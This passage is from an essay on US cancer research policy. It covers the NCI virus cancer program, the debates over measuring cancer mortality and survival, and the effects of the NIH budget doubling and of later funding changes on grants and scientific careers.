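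Contractors did rule out some suspected causes. They largely ruled out the 31 known human adenoviruses, which cause colds and similar illnesses and can produce tumors in animals. A scientist who took part recalls in *Steve Oroszlan* that after the negative result his group could no longer justify working on adenoviruses and quickly had to find a new subject. A survey in California compared about 800 households in which someone had cancer with more than 1,000 in which nobody did, and found no sign that living with a cat raised the risk. These results were useful, and contracts for a defined task suited this kind of work well.

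The debate over a hepatitis B vaccine shows how the program's goals could get in the way of preventing cancer. In 1978 the NCI's new director, Arthur Upton, convened eminent scientists to take stock. Baruch Blumberg, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering the virus, argued for a vaccine because of growing evidence linking the virus to liver cancer. David Baltimore, also a Nobel laureate, objected that nobody understood how the infection caused cancer. Blumberg replied that people often developed vaccines without knowing how a virus caused disease. As Scheffler tells it, Baltimore ended the argument by saying that preventing liver cancer in Africa would not fulfill their mandate to deal with cancer at home. Blumberg's proposal did not require a theory of cancer, because the virus and a disease that followed infection were already known. The hepatitis B vaccine has since become one of the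 most effective measures against cancer anywhere.

The program had less to do with HPV than its admirers suggest. The German virologist Harald zur Hausen proposed in 1976 that HPV caused cervical cancer, and researchers found the two most dangerous types in tumors in 1983, according to *Viral oncogenesis in cancer*. Douglas Lowy and John Schiller then developed the technology for the HPV vaccine in NCI laboratories, with NCI money, well after the program had closed. They had little experience with vaccines and were not looking for one at first, as the sociologist Natalie Aviles explains in *A Cutting-Edge Bureaucracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology.

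The case for HIV is stronger. Gallo's laboratory, which the NCI also funded directly, used its experience with retroviruses to help show that HIV causes AIDS. Another NCI team, under Samuel Broder, then did most of the early testing of AZT, the first effective drug. Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's institute for infectious diseases, traced what scientists knew about AIDS back to earlier research on viruses, cell genes and cancer, though the planners of 1964 could not have had AIDS in mind.

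### Oncogenes and the dispute over credit

The program's most important scientific legacy is a theory that contradicted its founding assumption. In 1969 Huebner and Todaro proposed that animals inherit virus genes, including an "oncogene" that can turn a cell cancerous, and that radiation, chemicals or aging might switch it on. They relied partly on inbred strains of mice in which rates of leukemia matched the amount of virus their cells produced, according to *Kirsten Ras oncogene*. They also knew that cells from apparently uninfected animals often contained viral proteins, as Varmus (2018) recalls in his Nobel lecture. If they were right, most cancers did not begin with an infection, and it was unclear which cancers a vaccine against infection would prevent.

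Biologists then learned to separate the cancer gene from the rest of a virus. Certain mutants of Rous's chicken virus multiplied at both 34°C and 41°C but turned cells cancerous only at the lower temperature. A single gene, *src*, made the cells cancerous, and the virus did not need it to reproduce. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues in San Francisco reported a close relative of *src* in the DNA of healthy birds. An ancestor of the virus had picked up the gene from a cell. Huebner and Todaro had been right that normal cells carry genes that can cause cancer, but wrong about where the genes came from.

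The 1969 theory can be credited to the program because Huebner and Todaro were NCI employees and leaders of the program. Aviles says that the NCI funded most of Bishop and Varmus's research, which began as an effort to test the retrovirus idea. But the NCI awarded both grants and contracts, and she does not say how much came from each. Private money also mattered. In 1970, the biochemist Paul Berg applied to the American Cancer Society for funding to join pieces of DNA in a test tube with the help of a monkey tumor virus, an early step toward genetic engineering, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

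The program's share of the credit is easier to determine for reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that retroviruses use to copy RNA into DNA. Baltimore and Howard Temin discovered it independently. Neither had money from the program at the time, though it did supply Baltimore with virus. The program later provided $4.5 million worth of virus to others studying the enzyme, and officials claimed that this had produced ten years of progress in one or two. A prominent researcher in the field told Wade that the free virus was the reason "all this terrible work appeared".

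The critics Wade cited credited ordinary grants with most of the field's progress. One well-known virologist thought the field would be almost as far along without most of the contract research, and another insider said grants could have paid for the same work at a sixth to a tenth of the cost. But Huebner claimed the program was making discovery go 10 to 20 times faster. Nobody offered a calculation to support these figures.

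In *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory*, Scheffler and Aviles (2022) side more with Huebner. They argue that managers had to show progress toward a vaccine, so they built up the weak field's tools through a network of contracted laboratories. They say experiments with these tools then led directly to the idea that cancer genes belong to the cell. Their argument is convincing about the tools but weaker about the ideas. Even Wade's critics mostly agreed that grants would never have paid for some of Huebner's work on viral proteins, which cost about $1 million per gram of material. But Temin and Baltimore made their discovery without a contract, and a university laboratory had to correct the theory that Huebner and Todaro produced inside the program.

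The critics' comparison is also flawed. They compared $42 million of contracts with the discoveries that came from grants, but the grant holders used viruses, cells and antibodies that the contracts had helped make plentiful. A fair test would have given virologists the same $42 million in grants and let them buy their own supplies.

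## Measuring progress against cancer: mortality, incidence and survival

Scientists could argue for years about what the virus contracts had achieved, but the War on Cancer as a whole aimed to reduce cancer deaths, which the government already counted. Every state sends its death certificates to the National Center for Health Statistics, so anyone can check how many Americans die of cancer. Bailar and Smith (1986) examined the death figures in *Progress Against Cancer?* and concluded that the country was losing the war. This infuriated the National Cancer Institute, which preferred to count how many patients survived.

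### Three ways of counting

Incidence is the number of new cases per 100,000 people per year, and the mortality rate is the number of deaths per 100,000 people per year. Five-year survival is the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis. Some patients die of heart attacks or accidents, so statisticians usually report relative survival, which divides the patients' survival by that of similar people in the general population. CDC's *Relative Cancer Survival* matches the two groups by sex, race, place and socioeconomic status. If 60 of 100 patients and 80 of 100 similar people are alive after five years, relative survival is 75 percent.

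Survival rates cover only people diagnosed with cancer, while mortality and incidence rates cover the whole population. Survival can therefore change when doctors diagnose cancer earlier or more often, even if the same people die on the same days.

Suppose a tumor will kill a man at 70 whatever his doctors do. If he is diagnosed at 67, after he goes to a doctor with symptoms, he lives for three more years and counts as a death in the five-year survival statistics. If a screening test finds the tumor at 63, he lives for seven more years and counts as a survivor. For a hundred such patients, screening would raise five-year survival from 0 to 100 percent, though all of them would still die at 70. The four years between the two diagnoses are called lead time.

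Screening also finds tumors that would never have made anyone ill, which is called overdiagnosis. Suppose 1,000 people a year develop a dangerous cancer and 400 of them live at least five years, so survival is 40 percent. A new test then finds those 1,000 cancers and 500 harmless ones. All 500 people with harmless tumors are alive five years later, so survival rises to 900 out of 1,500, or 60 percent. Incidence has risen by half, but the number of people who die within five years is still 600.

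Something like this probably happened with prostate cancer. *Cancer Undefeated* (Bailar and Gornik, 1997) reports that its recorded incidence doubled between 1974 and 1990, from 65.6 to 131.8 per 100,000, as companies promoted a blood test for the disease. Mortality did not visibly change. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with breast cancer in 1974, when the public learned that the wives of the President and the Vice President both had it. Many women went for screening, and reported incidence jumped for a year without a matching change in deaths.

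Bailar and Smith's best evidence came from trials of lung cancer screening, because these had a randomly chosen comparison group. Doctors found more cancers in the screened group, found them earlier and recorded much higher survival, but overall mortality hardly differed between the groups.

In 2000 Gilbert Welch and two colleagues looked for the same pattern across the 20 most common solid tumors. Five-year survival had risen for every one of them since the early 1950s. The size of the rise was practically uncorrelated with the change in deaths from that cancer, but moderately correlated with the change in new diagnoses. One would expect this if much of the gain came from finding more tumors. But better treatment of a cancer that was really becoming more common could also leave mortality flat, so the result does not show that treatment failed.

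### Adjusting for age

Mortality has its own complications, the largest of which is age. Cancer kills far more old people than young ones, so an aging country will have more cancer deaths even if the risk at each age stays the same. Statisticians correct for this by calculating

adjusted rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where r is the death rate in each age group and w is that group's share of a fixed "standard" population, such as the American population of 1980.

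When death rates at different ages move in opposite directions, the choice of standard population can determine whether the age-adjusted rate rises or falls. Suppose the death rate falls from 40 to 30 per 100,000 among people under 55 and rises from 800 to 840 among people 55 and over. If 15 percent of the standard population is in the older group, the adjusted rate falls from 154 to 151.5. If 25 percent is, it rises from 230 to 232.5.

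### Bailar and Smith's case

The cancer institute had announced a goal of halving the cancer death rate by 2000. Bailar and Smith asked whether anything in the record up to 1982 made that plausible. They first showed how much the answer depended on the choice of measure. Their incidence and survival figures cover only white patients.

| Measure | Period | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
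| Deaths | 1962–1982 | 278,562 | 433,795 | +56% |
| Deaths per 100,000 | 1962–1982 | 151.0 | 188.8 | +25% |
| Deaths per 100,000, age-adjusted | 1962–1982 | 170.2 | 185.1 | +8.7% |
| New cases per 100,000, age-adjusted | 1973–1981 | 368.2 | 399.4 | +8.5% |
| Five-year relative survival | 1973–1978 | 46.8% | 49.2% | +5.1% |

They measured progress by the age-adjusted death rate for all cancers combined and found none. Changes in diagnosis affect this rate less than they affect incidence or survival, and combining all cancers stops anyone from picking out only the ones that improved.

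Colleagues objected that lung cancer, nearly all of it from smoking, dominated the total. Without lung cancer, an 8 percent rise in mortality since 1950 became a 13 percent fall. Bailar and Smith replied that it was only fair to exclude stomach and cervical cancer too, since they had declined for reasons that had little to do with treatment. With all three excluded, the mortality rate was 130.1 in 1950 and 128.9 in 1980. They called some 35 years of work on treatment "a qualified failure" and wanted to increase prevention research sharply, even if treatment research had to be cut.

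### The institute's reply

DeVita, then the NCI's director, and David Korn of Stanford answered that deaths in 1982 mostly reflected diagnosis and treatment between 1972 and 1975, before doctors had many of the newer therapies. Peter Greenwald, who ran the institute's prevention division, gave the example that 18 percent of the women who died of breast cancer in 1982 had been diagnosed before 1972 (The Cancer Letter, *DCPC Board Approves New CCOP RFA Following Addition Of Public Health, Education*, 1986). Greenwald thought survival was the earlier indicator because gains in clinical trials had always shown up later in mortality, as with childhood and testicular cancers.

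Bailar and Smith answered that breast cancer was an exception and caused only 9 percent of cancer deaths. Most people who die of cancer do so within two or three years of diagnosis, so any large improvement by 1981 should have appeared in the figures for 1983, and it hadn't. I think they had the stronger argument for cancers that kill quickly, but it didn't settle whether doctors everywhere were yet using the treatments that had worked in trials.

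Two epidemiologists at the University of Texas, Deborah del Junco and John Annegers, also objected, pointing out that between 1950 and 1980 cancer mortality had fallen in every age group under 50 and risen in every older group. Excluding lung, stomach and cervical cancer, it had fallen in every group under 65. They suspected that doctors in 1950 had missed many cancers in old people, since deaths put down to "senility" had fallen by more than cancer deaths had risen. Bailar and Smith noted that, in absolute terms, the rate had dropped by about 8 per 100,000 among people in their early thirties but risen by 125 among those aged 65 to 69.

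Another critic proposed counting the years of life lost to cancer before age 65, a measure that had improved by 4 percent between 1979 and 1984. Bailar and Smith objected that it gave no weight to deaths after 65. The disagreement was about how much a death at 30 should count relative to a death at 70, which statistics can't settle.

Some of the letters also questioned prevention. Albert Braverman, a cancer specialist in Brooklyn, asked how many cancers besides lung cancer anyone knew how to prevent, and wanted the money to go to basic research. Jan van Eys, who treated children in Houston, wrote that "one has to understand in order to prevent." Lung cancer is a counterexample, because long before biologists understood how smoke damages a cell, people could avoid most of it by not smoking. But for most other cancers, nobody had found a cause as large and avoidable as cigarettes.

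### The rematch in 1997

Bailar analyzed cancer mortality again with Heather Gornik, using deaths from 1970 to 1994 and adjusting the rates for age to the 1990 population. The adjusted rate rose from 189.6 per 100,000 to a peak of 203.0 in 1991, then fell slightly to 200.9. Between 1970 and 1994, the rate fell by about a quarter among people under 55 and rose by 15 to 20 percent among older people. Death rates for the main childhood cancers halved, entirely because of better treatment, but children under 15 accounted for only 1,699 of the 529,904 cancer deaths in 1993.

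The National Cancer Institute (1997) had announced that cancer mortality had fallen 2.6 percent since 1991, while Bailar and Gornik reported a fall of 1 percent. The institute had included preliminary figures for 1995 and used the younger population of 1970 as its standard, which gave more weight to the ages at which mortality had fallen most. Both sides expected the decline to continue.

They disagreed about what had caused it and what to fund next. Bailar and Gornik credited less smoking and earlier detection, and wanted a "substantial realignment" toward prevention. In interviews, Bailar estimated that the institute spent four dollars on treatment research for every dollar on prevention, and he wanted a two-to-one ratio in favor of prevention. According to The Cancer Letter's *In Aftermath Of NEJM Article, Critic Bailar Declares The Defeat Of Cancer* (1997), when a reporter asked for the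 basis of that ratio, he called it a "rubber number" drawn from 40 years of following the field. The panel of 1970 had chosen its budget by a similarly rough estimate.

Samuel Broder, a former director of the institute, thought it was "insane" to credit early detection and not treatment, because finding a tumor helps only if doctors can treat it. DeVita said that molecular biology had been the institute's best investment in prevention. Bailar and Gornik admitted that nobody had yet worked out how to prevent most cancers, and that prevention research might disappoint as badly as treatment research had. Their evidence showed that the old strategy had done less than its backers had promised, but it could not show that a different one would do better.

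### The record now

The death rate kept falling, and by 2023 it was 34 percent below its 1991 peak, according to the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026). The report estimates that 4.8 million fewer people died of cancer than would have if the peak rates had persisted. The society still expects about 626,000 Americans to die of cancer in 2026, far more than in 1982, because the population is larger and older.

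Measuring from the peak somewhat overstates the progress. In Bailar and Gornik's series, the rate in 1991 was 7 percent higher than in 1970, so today's rate is probably a little under 30 percent below its level just before the National Cancer Act. The institute missed its goal for 2000 by a wide margin. Jemal, Ward and Thun (2010) calculated in *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* that even in 2006, the death rate was only 21 percent below its peak for men and 12 percent for women. In 2022 the White House revived the target of halving the rate, this time over 25 years.

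Five-year relative survival for all cancers combined has risen from about 50 percent in the mid-1970s to 70 percent. Some of the largest gains since the mid-1990s have come in cancers that used to kill almost everyone who had them.

| Cancer | Five-year survival, mid-1990s | Five-year survival, 2015–2021 diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Myeloma | 32% | 62% |
| Liver | 7% | 22% |
| Lung, all stages | 15% | 28% |
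| Lung, spread to distant organs | 2% | 10% |
| Melanoma, spread to distant organs | 16% | 35% |
| Rectal, spread to distant organs | 8% | 18% |
| All cancers, spread to distant organs | 17% | 35% |

Screening can't easily explain the survival gains in cancers that had already spread, since it aims to find tumors before they spread. Better scans may explain a small part of the gains, because they reveal tiny distant tumors that doctors would once have missed, which moves healthier patients into this group. But a doubling of survival, together with falling mortality, is good evidence that treatment has improved. Bailar told reporters in 1997 that he no longer believed wonderful cures were waiting to be found, which was too pessimistic, at least for melanoma.

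### Prevention, screening and treatment

In *Estimation of cancer deaths averted from prevention, screening, and treatment efforts, 1975-2020*, Goddard, Feuer and colleagues (2024) used computer models of breast, cervical, colorectal, lung and prostate cancer to estimate how much each kind of effort contributed. They ran each model under four scenarios, listed in the health magazine POZ: no advances, advances in prevention and screening only, advances in treatment only, and all of these advances together. The number of deaths averted is the difference in deaths between the first scenario and the last.

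About 5.9 million cancer deaths were averted between 1975 and 2020, 80 percent of them through prevention and screening. Lung cancer accounted for 3.45 million of the averted deaths, according to Science News' *Cancer screening and quitting smoking have saved nearly 6 million lives*, and Goddard and colleagues attribute 98 percent of those to people smoking less. Screening accounted for 56 percent of the averted deaths from prostate cancer.

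The headline result therefore mostly reflects the decline in smoking. Without lung cancer, treatment accounts for roughly 45 percent of the remaining 2.5 million averted deaths. The choice of cancers also makes treatment look less important. The five include those with established screening tests and the one with the best-known avoidable cause, but leave out childhood leukemia, Hodgkin's disease, testicular cancer and myeloma, where drugs have made a great difference. The study also ends in 2020, only a few years after lung cancer treatment began to do much more than relieve symptoms.

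The models also depend on a hypothetical scenario in which prevention, screening and treatment stayed as they were in 1975. Researchers can check a model against the deaths that occurred, but not against those that would have occurred without mammograms or new drugs. Broder's objection applies here too. If a scan finds a tumor early and a new drug then cures it, the patient may have needed both, so any division of the credit is partly a convention.

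Even so, the estimate for lung cancer is so large that smoking would still rank first under any reasonable change in the assumptions. Doctors had known how to prevent most lung cancer since at least 1964, and smoking among American men fell from 52 percent in 1963 to about 35 percent in 1983. Bailar and Gornik thought the government had played little part in this decline. In 1986 Lewis Kuller, an adviser to the cancer institute, called the amount the NIH spent on smoking "ridiculous" given the size of the problem. The largest saving of life in the War on Cancer therefore owed little to the research surge of the 1970s.

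### What the 1971 money did

The faster rise in cancer mortality after the 1971 law does not show that the law did harm. Mortality rose by about 0.1 percent a year from 1950 to 1975 and by 0.3 percent a year from 1975 to 1993. But many of those who died in the 1980s had started smoking in the 1940s and 1950s, and a laboratory finding from 1975 might not have reached patients until the 1990s or later. The death rate in any year therefore reflects decades of habits, discoveries and medical practice, and a simple before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the money from 1971.

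The War on Cancer covered the whole United States at once, so there is no domestic comparison group. Other countries are the obvious substitute, and many of them show similar trends. In 1986 four World Health Organization officials reported that, across 28 developed countries between 1960 and 1980, cancer mortality had risen by 19 percent among men, driven by lung cancer, and fallen by 2 percent among women. Cancer death rates later began to fall outside the United States too. La Vecchia, Negri and Carioli (2021), in *Progress in cancer epidemiology*, estimated that the countries of the European Union avoided almost 5 million cancer deaths between 1989 and 2021. A third of the avoided deaths were from stomach cancer, which has been declining worldwide for decades for reasons researchers only partly understand. Canadian cancer death rates peaked more than 30 years ago, according to *Progress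 in site-specific cancer mortality in Canada over the last 70 years*.

These countries did not pass the National Cancer Act, but their doctors read American journals and prescribed drugs that American money had helped to develop. Similar trends abroad could mean either that the surge made little difference or that other countries benefited from it too, and death rates alone do not show which.

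## Turning budgets into laboratories and careers: the NIH doubling

Research money affects laboratories and careers long before it can affect death rates, and those earlier effects are much easier to trace. The best-documented case is the doubling of the NIH budget, from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003.

In 1997 the Senate voted unanimously to double the NIH's budget (Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Gomez Diaz, *Magnified Effects of Changes in NIH Research Funding Levels*, 2012). Three scientists from a federation of biology societies then predicted bolder research proposals and more young scientists running their own laboratories (White, *How We’re Unintentionally Defunding the National Institutes of Health*). But in 2006 the NIH made fewer awards of its main type than in 1998, although its budget was still about 50% larger after inflation.

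### Where the money went

The NIH's main award is the R01, a grant that usually lasts four years and supports a team led by one scientist, the principal investigator. Most academic biologists need an R01 to run a laboratory. The figures below cover R01s and a few similar grants, including renewals, and come from *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* by the economists Freeman and Van Reenen (2009).

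| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from first-time applicants | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Awards to them | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Their success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from scientists with earlier grants | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Awards to them | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Their success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

During the doubling, the NIH spent its extra grant money about equally on more grants and on larger ones. The number of research grants it was paying for rose 37 percent, from 33,703 to 46,081. The average yearly payment per grant rose 38 percent, to about $400,000, while research costs rose about 20 percent. Larger grants let each laboratory do more, but they also meant the NIH could award fewer grants once its budget stopped growing.

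Several universities also built laboratories with their own money and admitted more graduate students, expecting to win the grants to support them, according to Larson and colleagues. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* reports that medical schools employed 48 percent more faculty with PhDs in 2004 than in 1993, and that the number then leveled off. Universities had also come to rely more on research grants, or "soft money", to pay faculty salaries.

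Professors could hire postdocs, recent PhDs who work for a few years in someone else's laboratory, much faster than universities could create permanent posts. According to *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, laboratories filled many of the new jobs with people trained abroad because training a PhD takes years.

The imbalance between postdocs and permanent jobs predated the doubling. The life sciences had 54 postdocs for every 100 tenured professors in 1987 and 77 by 1999. During the doubling, the number of postdocs in biology grew by 18 percent and the number of senior faculty in the life sciences by 13 percent, so the ratio worsened only slightly. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s found academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen thought that at most 20 to 30 percent of those in the 2000s could expect a post in academic research. Many of the others stayed in science. More of the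 1992–94 winners of one prestigious NIH fellowship went into industry than into tenured research posts.

### The arithmetic of four-year grants

The NIH pays for most grants one year at a time, so each year's budget has to cover the grants of the previous three years before it can pay for any new ones. Larson and colleagues write this as

F(y) = B(y) − [F(y−1) + F(y−2) + F(y−3)]

where B is the budget in year y and F is the money for new grants. Suppose every grant costs 1 a year and the budget has stood at 100 for a long time. Old grants take 75, and 25 new ones can start. The table shows what happens if the budget then grows by 15 percent a year for five years and stops.

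| Year | Budget | Promised to old grants | New grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 1 | 115 | 75 | 40 |
| 2 | 132 | 90 | 42 |
| 3 | 152 | 107 | 45 |
| 4 | 175 | 127 | 48 |
| 5 | 201 | 135 | 66 |
| 6 | 201 | 159 | 42 |
| 7 | 201 | 156 | 45 |

Each year the agency can replace the grants that have just ended and add as many more as its budget growth will pay for. In year 5, the 40 grants from year 1 have ended and the budget has grown by enough to fund 26 more, so the agency can start 66. In year 6, the 42 grants from year 2 have ended and the budget hasn't grown, so the agency can start only 42. New awards fall by 36 percent without any cut to the budget.

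Starting from a steady budget, a 1 percent change in the total changes the money for new four-year grants by 4 percent. A temporary increase is especially disruptive. If the budget rises from 100 to 125 for one year, 50 grants can start that year and none the next. The NIH went through a milder version of this after 2009, when it received about $9 billion in economic stimulus money over two years. Akst's *NIH Grants Funding Drops* reports that the success rate for NIH grant applications fell to 17.4 percent in fiscal 2011, then the lowest ever.

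The drop after the doubling was smaller than in the model, because real grants vary in length and officials can adjust their size. The NIH's money for new grants rose by 31 percent in 1999 and 16 percent in 2000, then more slowly. It still grew by 2 percent in 2004, before inflation, and fell by 5 percent in 2005. Even so, the number of new and renewed R01s fell by about 20 percent over three years.

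### The hard landing

A hard landing is the fall in new awards and jobs when a fast-growing research budget stops growing. The NIH budget grew by 3 percent in 2004 and 2.2 percent in 2005, then hardly changed in 2006 and 2007. Adjusted for consumer prices, it was 6.6 percent lower in 2007 than in 2004, and Freeman and Van Reenen cite a forecast that it would be 13.4 percent lower by 2009. Research costs were rising faster than consumer prices, and adjusted for those costs, the budget had fallen 10.9 percent by 2007. Elias Zerhouni, then NIH director, said that even in the worst case "people really didn't think that the NIH budget would go below inflation". The number of principal investigators in the agency's own laboratories fell by 9 percent.

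Scientists responded by applying more often. Applications for R01s and similar grants grew by 21 percent during the five years of the doubling and by another 18 percent in the three years after it. Successful applicants for new grants needed an average of 1.7 submissions per award in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007. The NIH funded 17 percent of new proposals on first submission in 2003 but only 8 percent in 2007.

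Freeman and Van Reenen explain this behavior with a small model. A scientist wants one grant worth V, has a chance p of winning with any one proposal, and spends w on writing it. A second proposal helps only if the first fails, so it is worth writing when

p(1 − p)V > w

Tighter funding gives scientists more reason to submit a second grant proposal. If each proposal has a 90 percent chance of being funded, a second raises a scientist's chance of winning at least one grant by 9 percentage points. If tighter funding cuts the chance for each proposal to 60 percent, a second adds 24 points. Good scientists who once wrote one proposal now write two, which leaves them less time for research and for reviewing their colleagues' proposals. Poor odds may also lead scientists to choose safer projects.

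### What it costs to grow quickly

Freeman and Van Reenen argue that the NIH could have supported more research in the long run if its budget had grown gradually. Growth has adjustment costs, such as recruiting and training staff, fitting out laboratories and interrupting work in the existing ones. They assume that these costs rise faster than the growth itself, because building five laboratories at once probably causes more than five times the disruption of building one. With the usual quadratic form, the total cost of an expansion is

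C = a(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)

where g is the growth in each year, as a percentage of the original level, and a is a constant for how disruptive growth is. Doubling in five equal steps of 20 costs 5 × 20² = 2,000 times a. Doubling in ten steps of 10 costs 10 × 10² = 1,000 times a, or half as much.

The slower plan also pays for less research. Over the ten years, the five-step plan funds as much research as 18 years at the original level, and the ten-step plan only 15.5. A government that urgently needs results might reasonably accept the faster plan's higher adjustment cost. Freeman and Van Reenen say in a note that their analysis leaves out any special advantage of getting results early, though they expect rising adjustment costs to outweigh it eventually. They also say a sudden jump would be better if most of the cost were fixed and unrecoverable, like the cost of a building a university needs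 however quickly it hires, but they consider this unlikely for a whole research system. They cite studies that found high adjustment costs in research, several of them on companies, but they did not estimate the constant for university biology.

Their argument about who bears the cost is stronger. If K is the number of scientists, I the number of newcomers and δ the share who leave each year, then

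Kₜ = Iₜ + (1 − δ)Kₜ₋₁

Suppose a field has 100 scientists and 5 percent leave each year, which creates 5 openings. If the field grows by 15 percent a year, it has 20 openings in the first year and 35 in the fifth. If growth then stops, the field has twice as many scientists as at the start but only 10 openings a year. Professors with permanent posts can mostly keep them, but students who entered during the boom finish their training just as openings become scarce. University science grew much less than 15 percent a year, so the real drop in openings was smaller, but it also fell on students who had entered during the boom.

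### Surge, stop or hiring incentives

Success rates held up through the doubling and collapsed only afterward, which suggests that the halt in budget growth was responsible. Critics such as White therefore blame Congress for building up a research system and then letting it decay. By his figures, the budget requested for 2014 would have bought 23 percent less than the budget of 2003. According to *The writing on the wall*, the NIH budget grew by about 9 percent a year between 1970 and 1998. If it had kept growing at that rate, it would have reached about $29.5 billion in 2007, roughly what the NIH actually received that year. In effect, Congress had given biomedicine several years' growth early and then withheld the growth that would normally have followed.

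But a budget that grows by 9 percent a year doubles every eight years, and no government can keep that up. In *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws*, Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues (2014) blame the long-held assumption that rapid growth would never end. In their view, a slower rise would only have postponed the trouble, because universities had organized themselves to depend on constant growth.

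*A fair deal for PhD students and postdocs* (Bourne, 2013) explains that students and postdocs, paid mainly from research grants, do most of the laboratory work, so a professor who wants more results has to train more people. The economist Paula Stephan, whom White quotes, compares the system to a pyramid scheme. A professor who employs three postdocs at a time, for three years each, trains about 30 of them in a 30-year career. If the field stays the same size, it needs only one of them to replace the professor. Soft money adds to the problem because it lets a university hire faculty without guaranteeing their full salaries.

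One comparison that supports this explanation is with the National Science Foundation, which funds most other academic science. Its budget grew more modestly in these years and did not double, yet its success rate still fell from 30 percent in 1997 to 21 percent in 2006, as applications rose by 58 percent and awards by 13 percent. Scientists applied more even though the foundation had made its grants larger, partly to reduce the time they spent applying.

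The other comparison is with the NIH's later history. Its budget, adjusted for research costs, fell for about a decade from its 2003 peak and then recovered almost completely, according to *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* (2026) by Berg, who directed one of the NIH's institutes from 2003 to 2011. The success rate for all research project grants had been above 30 percent during the doubling, but it stayed at around 20 percent even as the money returned, because so many more people were applying. The number of principal investigators with NIH grants had risen from over 15,000 in 1980 to a peak of about 27,000 in 2012, according to Boise State University's *Award Rates, Success Rates and Funding Rates Demystified* (2015).

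The age at which scientists win their first major grant also started rising well before the surge. The average was 35.2 in 1970, 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. Larson and colleagues attribute a two-year jump to the doubling, because established scientists were better placed to win the new money. The NIH's own analysis partly supports them. It found that funding became concentrated among fewer researchers when the budget changed rapidly, according to Research Professional News' *Top researchers—often old, white and male—gain most from budget shifts*. Freeman and Van Reenen see mainly a longer trend, which the NIH could have used its new money to reverse but didn't.

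The evidence is consistent with two causes. The sudden stop after a steep rise explains why awards fell so sharply between 2003 and 2006. The way universities staff their laboratories better explains why young scientists were already struggling before 1998, and why the odds remained poor after most of the money had come back. A smoother budget would have prevented much of the fall in awards but would have done little about these longer-running difficulties.

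### Proposed remedies

Freeman and Van Reenen would replace the goal of doubling with a target for research spending relative to the size of the economy, which the government would approach gradually. They also propose adding a small stabilization charge to each grant, because Congress sets budgets every year and can't easily bind future Congresses. Universities would save the money from this charge while budgets were rising and use it to keep laboratories going when growth stopped. Alternatively, the government could divert part of its tax credits for company research into a fund for basic research. They admit that the evidence is too thin to predict how well either fund would work.

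They also want agencies to favor a young scientist over an equally good older one. A grant produces knowledge that everyone can use, but it also makes the scientist more capable, and a younger scientist has more years left to use that experience. Earlier independence might also attract more students to science. But older scientists may pass on what they learn to more students, and in a fast-moving field the experience may be out of date long before a young scientist retires.

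Larson and colleagues used a computer to find the yearly budgets that would cause the least disruption, and found that even a five-year doubling need not end in a drop in new grants. In the earlier example, the budget would go from 100 to 110, 135, 160, 185 and 200, with smaller steps at the beginning and end. New grants would rise from 25 to 35, then to 50, and stay there. This would smooth the number of awards, but universities might still take the larger steps in the middle as a promise of further growth. Larson and colleagues also tried mixing three-year and five-year grants with the usual four-year ones. This nearly removed the drop after the doubling, but it didn't reduce the first year's jump unless the NIH began the mixing several years in advance.

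### The NIH budget in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the number of new awards fell sharply again without a budget cut. The NIH had $48.5 billion that year and spent slightly more on grants than the year before, according to its *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). The figures below cover all NIH research project grants.

| Fiscal year | Applications | New and renewed awards | Success rate | Average grant |
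|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 51,883 | 11,052 | 21.3% | $609,790 |
| 2024 | 55,418 | 10,265 | 18.5% | $620,265 |
| 2025 | 62,592 | 8,161 | 13.0% | $675,426 |

The main new factor was a change in how the NIH pays for grants. In June 2025 it began setting aside half of the money it had left for new and renewed project grants to fund awards in full at the start. A four-year grant paid this way takes four times as much from the first year's budget. In the earlier example, an agency that spent half of its 25 for new grants this way could start fewer than 16 grants instead of 25.

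The loss should be temporary, because a grant that the NIH has already paid for needs no money from later budgets. If the budget stays the same, the number of new awards eventually returns to its old level. The administration argued that the change would free more money for new projects once the older commitments had run out. Berg accepts that this is partly true but sees little benefit for scientists, since the NIH already continued 98 to 99 percent of its grants from year to year. He estimated that a 4 percent budget increase would have covered the cost of the transition, with another 2.7 percent needed to keep up with inflation. The administration had instead proposed cutting the NIH by 40 percent. If the NIH had committed three-quarters of its grant money to existing projects, as in the simple model, it could not have paid even for those after such a cut.

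Congress rejected the cut and limited upfront funding in 2026 to the amount used in 2025. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), which counts all kinds of NIH grants, shows that new and renewed awards fell by 19 percent in 2025 and then recovered in 2026 to within 2 percent of their 2024 level. The total number of grants, including continuing ones, kept falling, from about 64,000 in 2024 to 58,500 in 2025 and 56,600 in 2026.

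Young scientists were among those who lost out in 2025. The share of early-career applicants who won an R01 or similar grant fell from 29.8 percent in 2023 to 18.9 percent in 2025 (NIH, 2026). The number of scientists winning their first such grant fell from 2,254 in 2024 to 1,735 in 2025, while their median age stayed at about 42, according to the NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026). At the National Cancer Institute, the success rate fell from 14 to 9 percent in a single year, according to its *Number of RPG Awards*. At a White House science summit in October 2026, NIH announced a record number of grants supporting early-career investigators (NIH, 2026).

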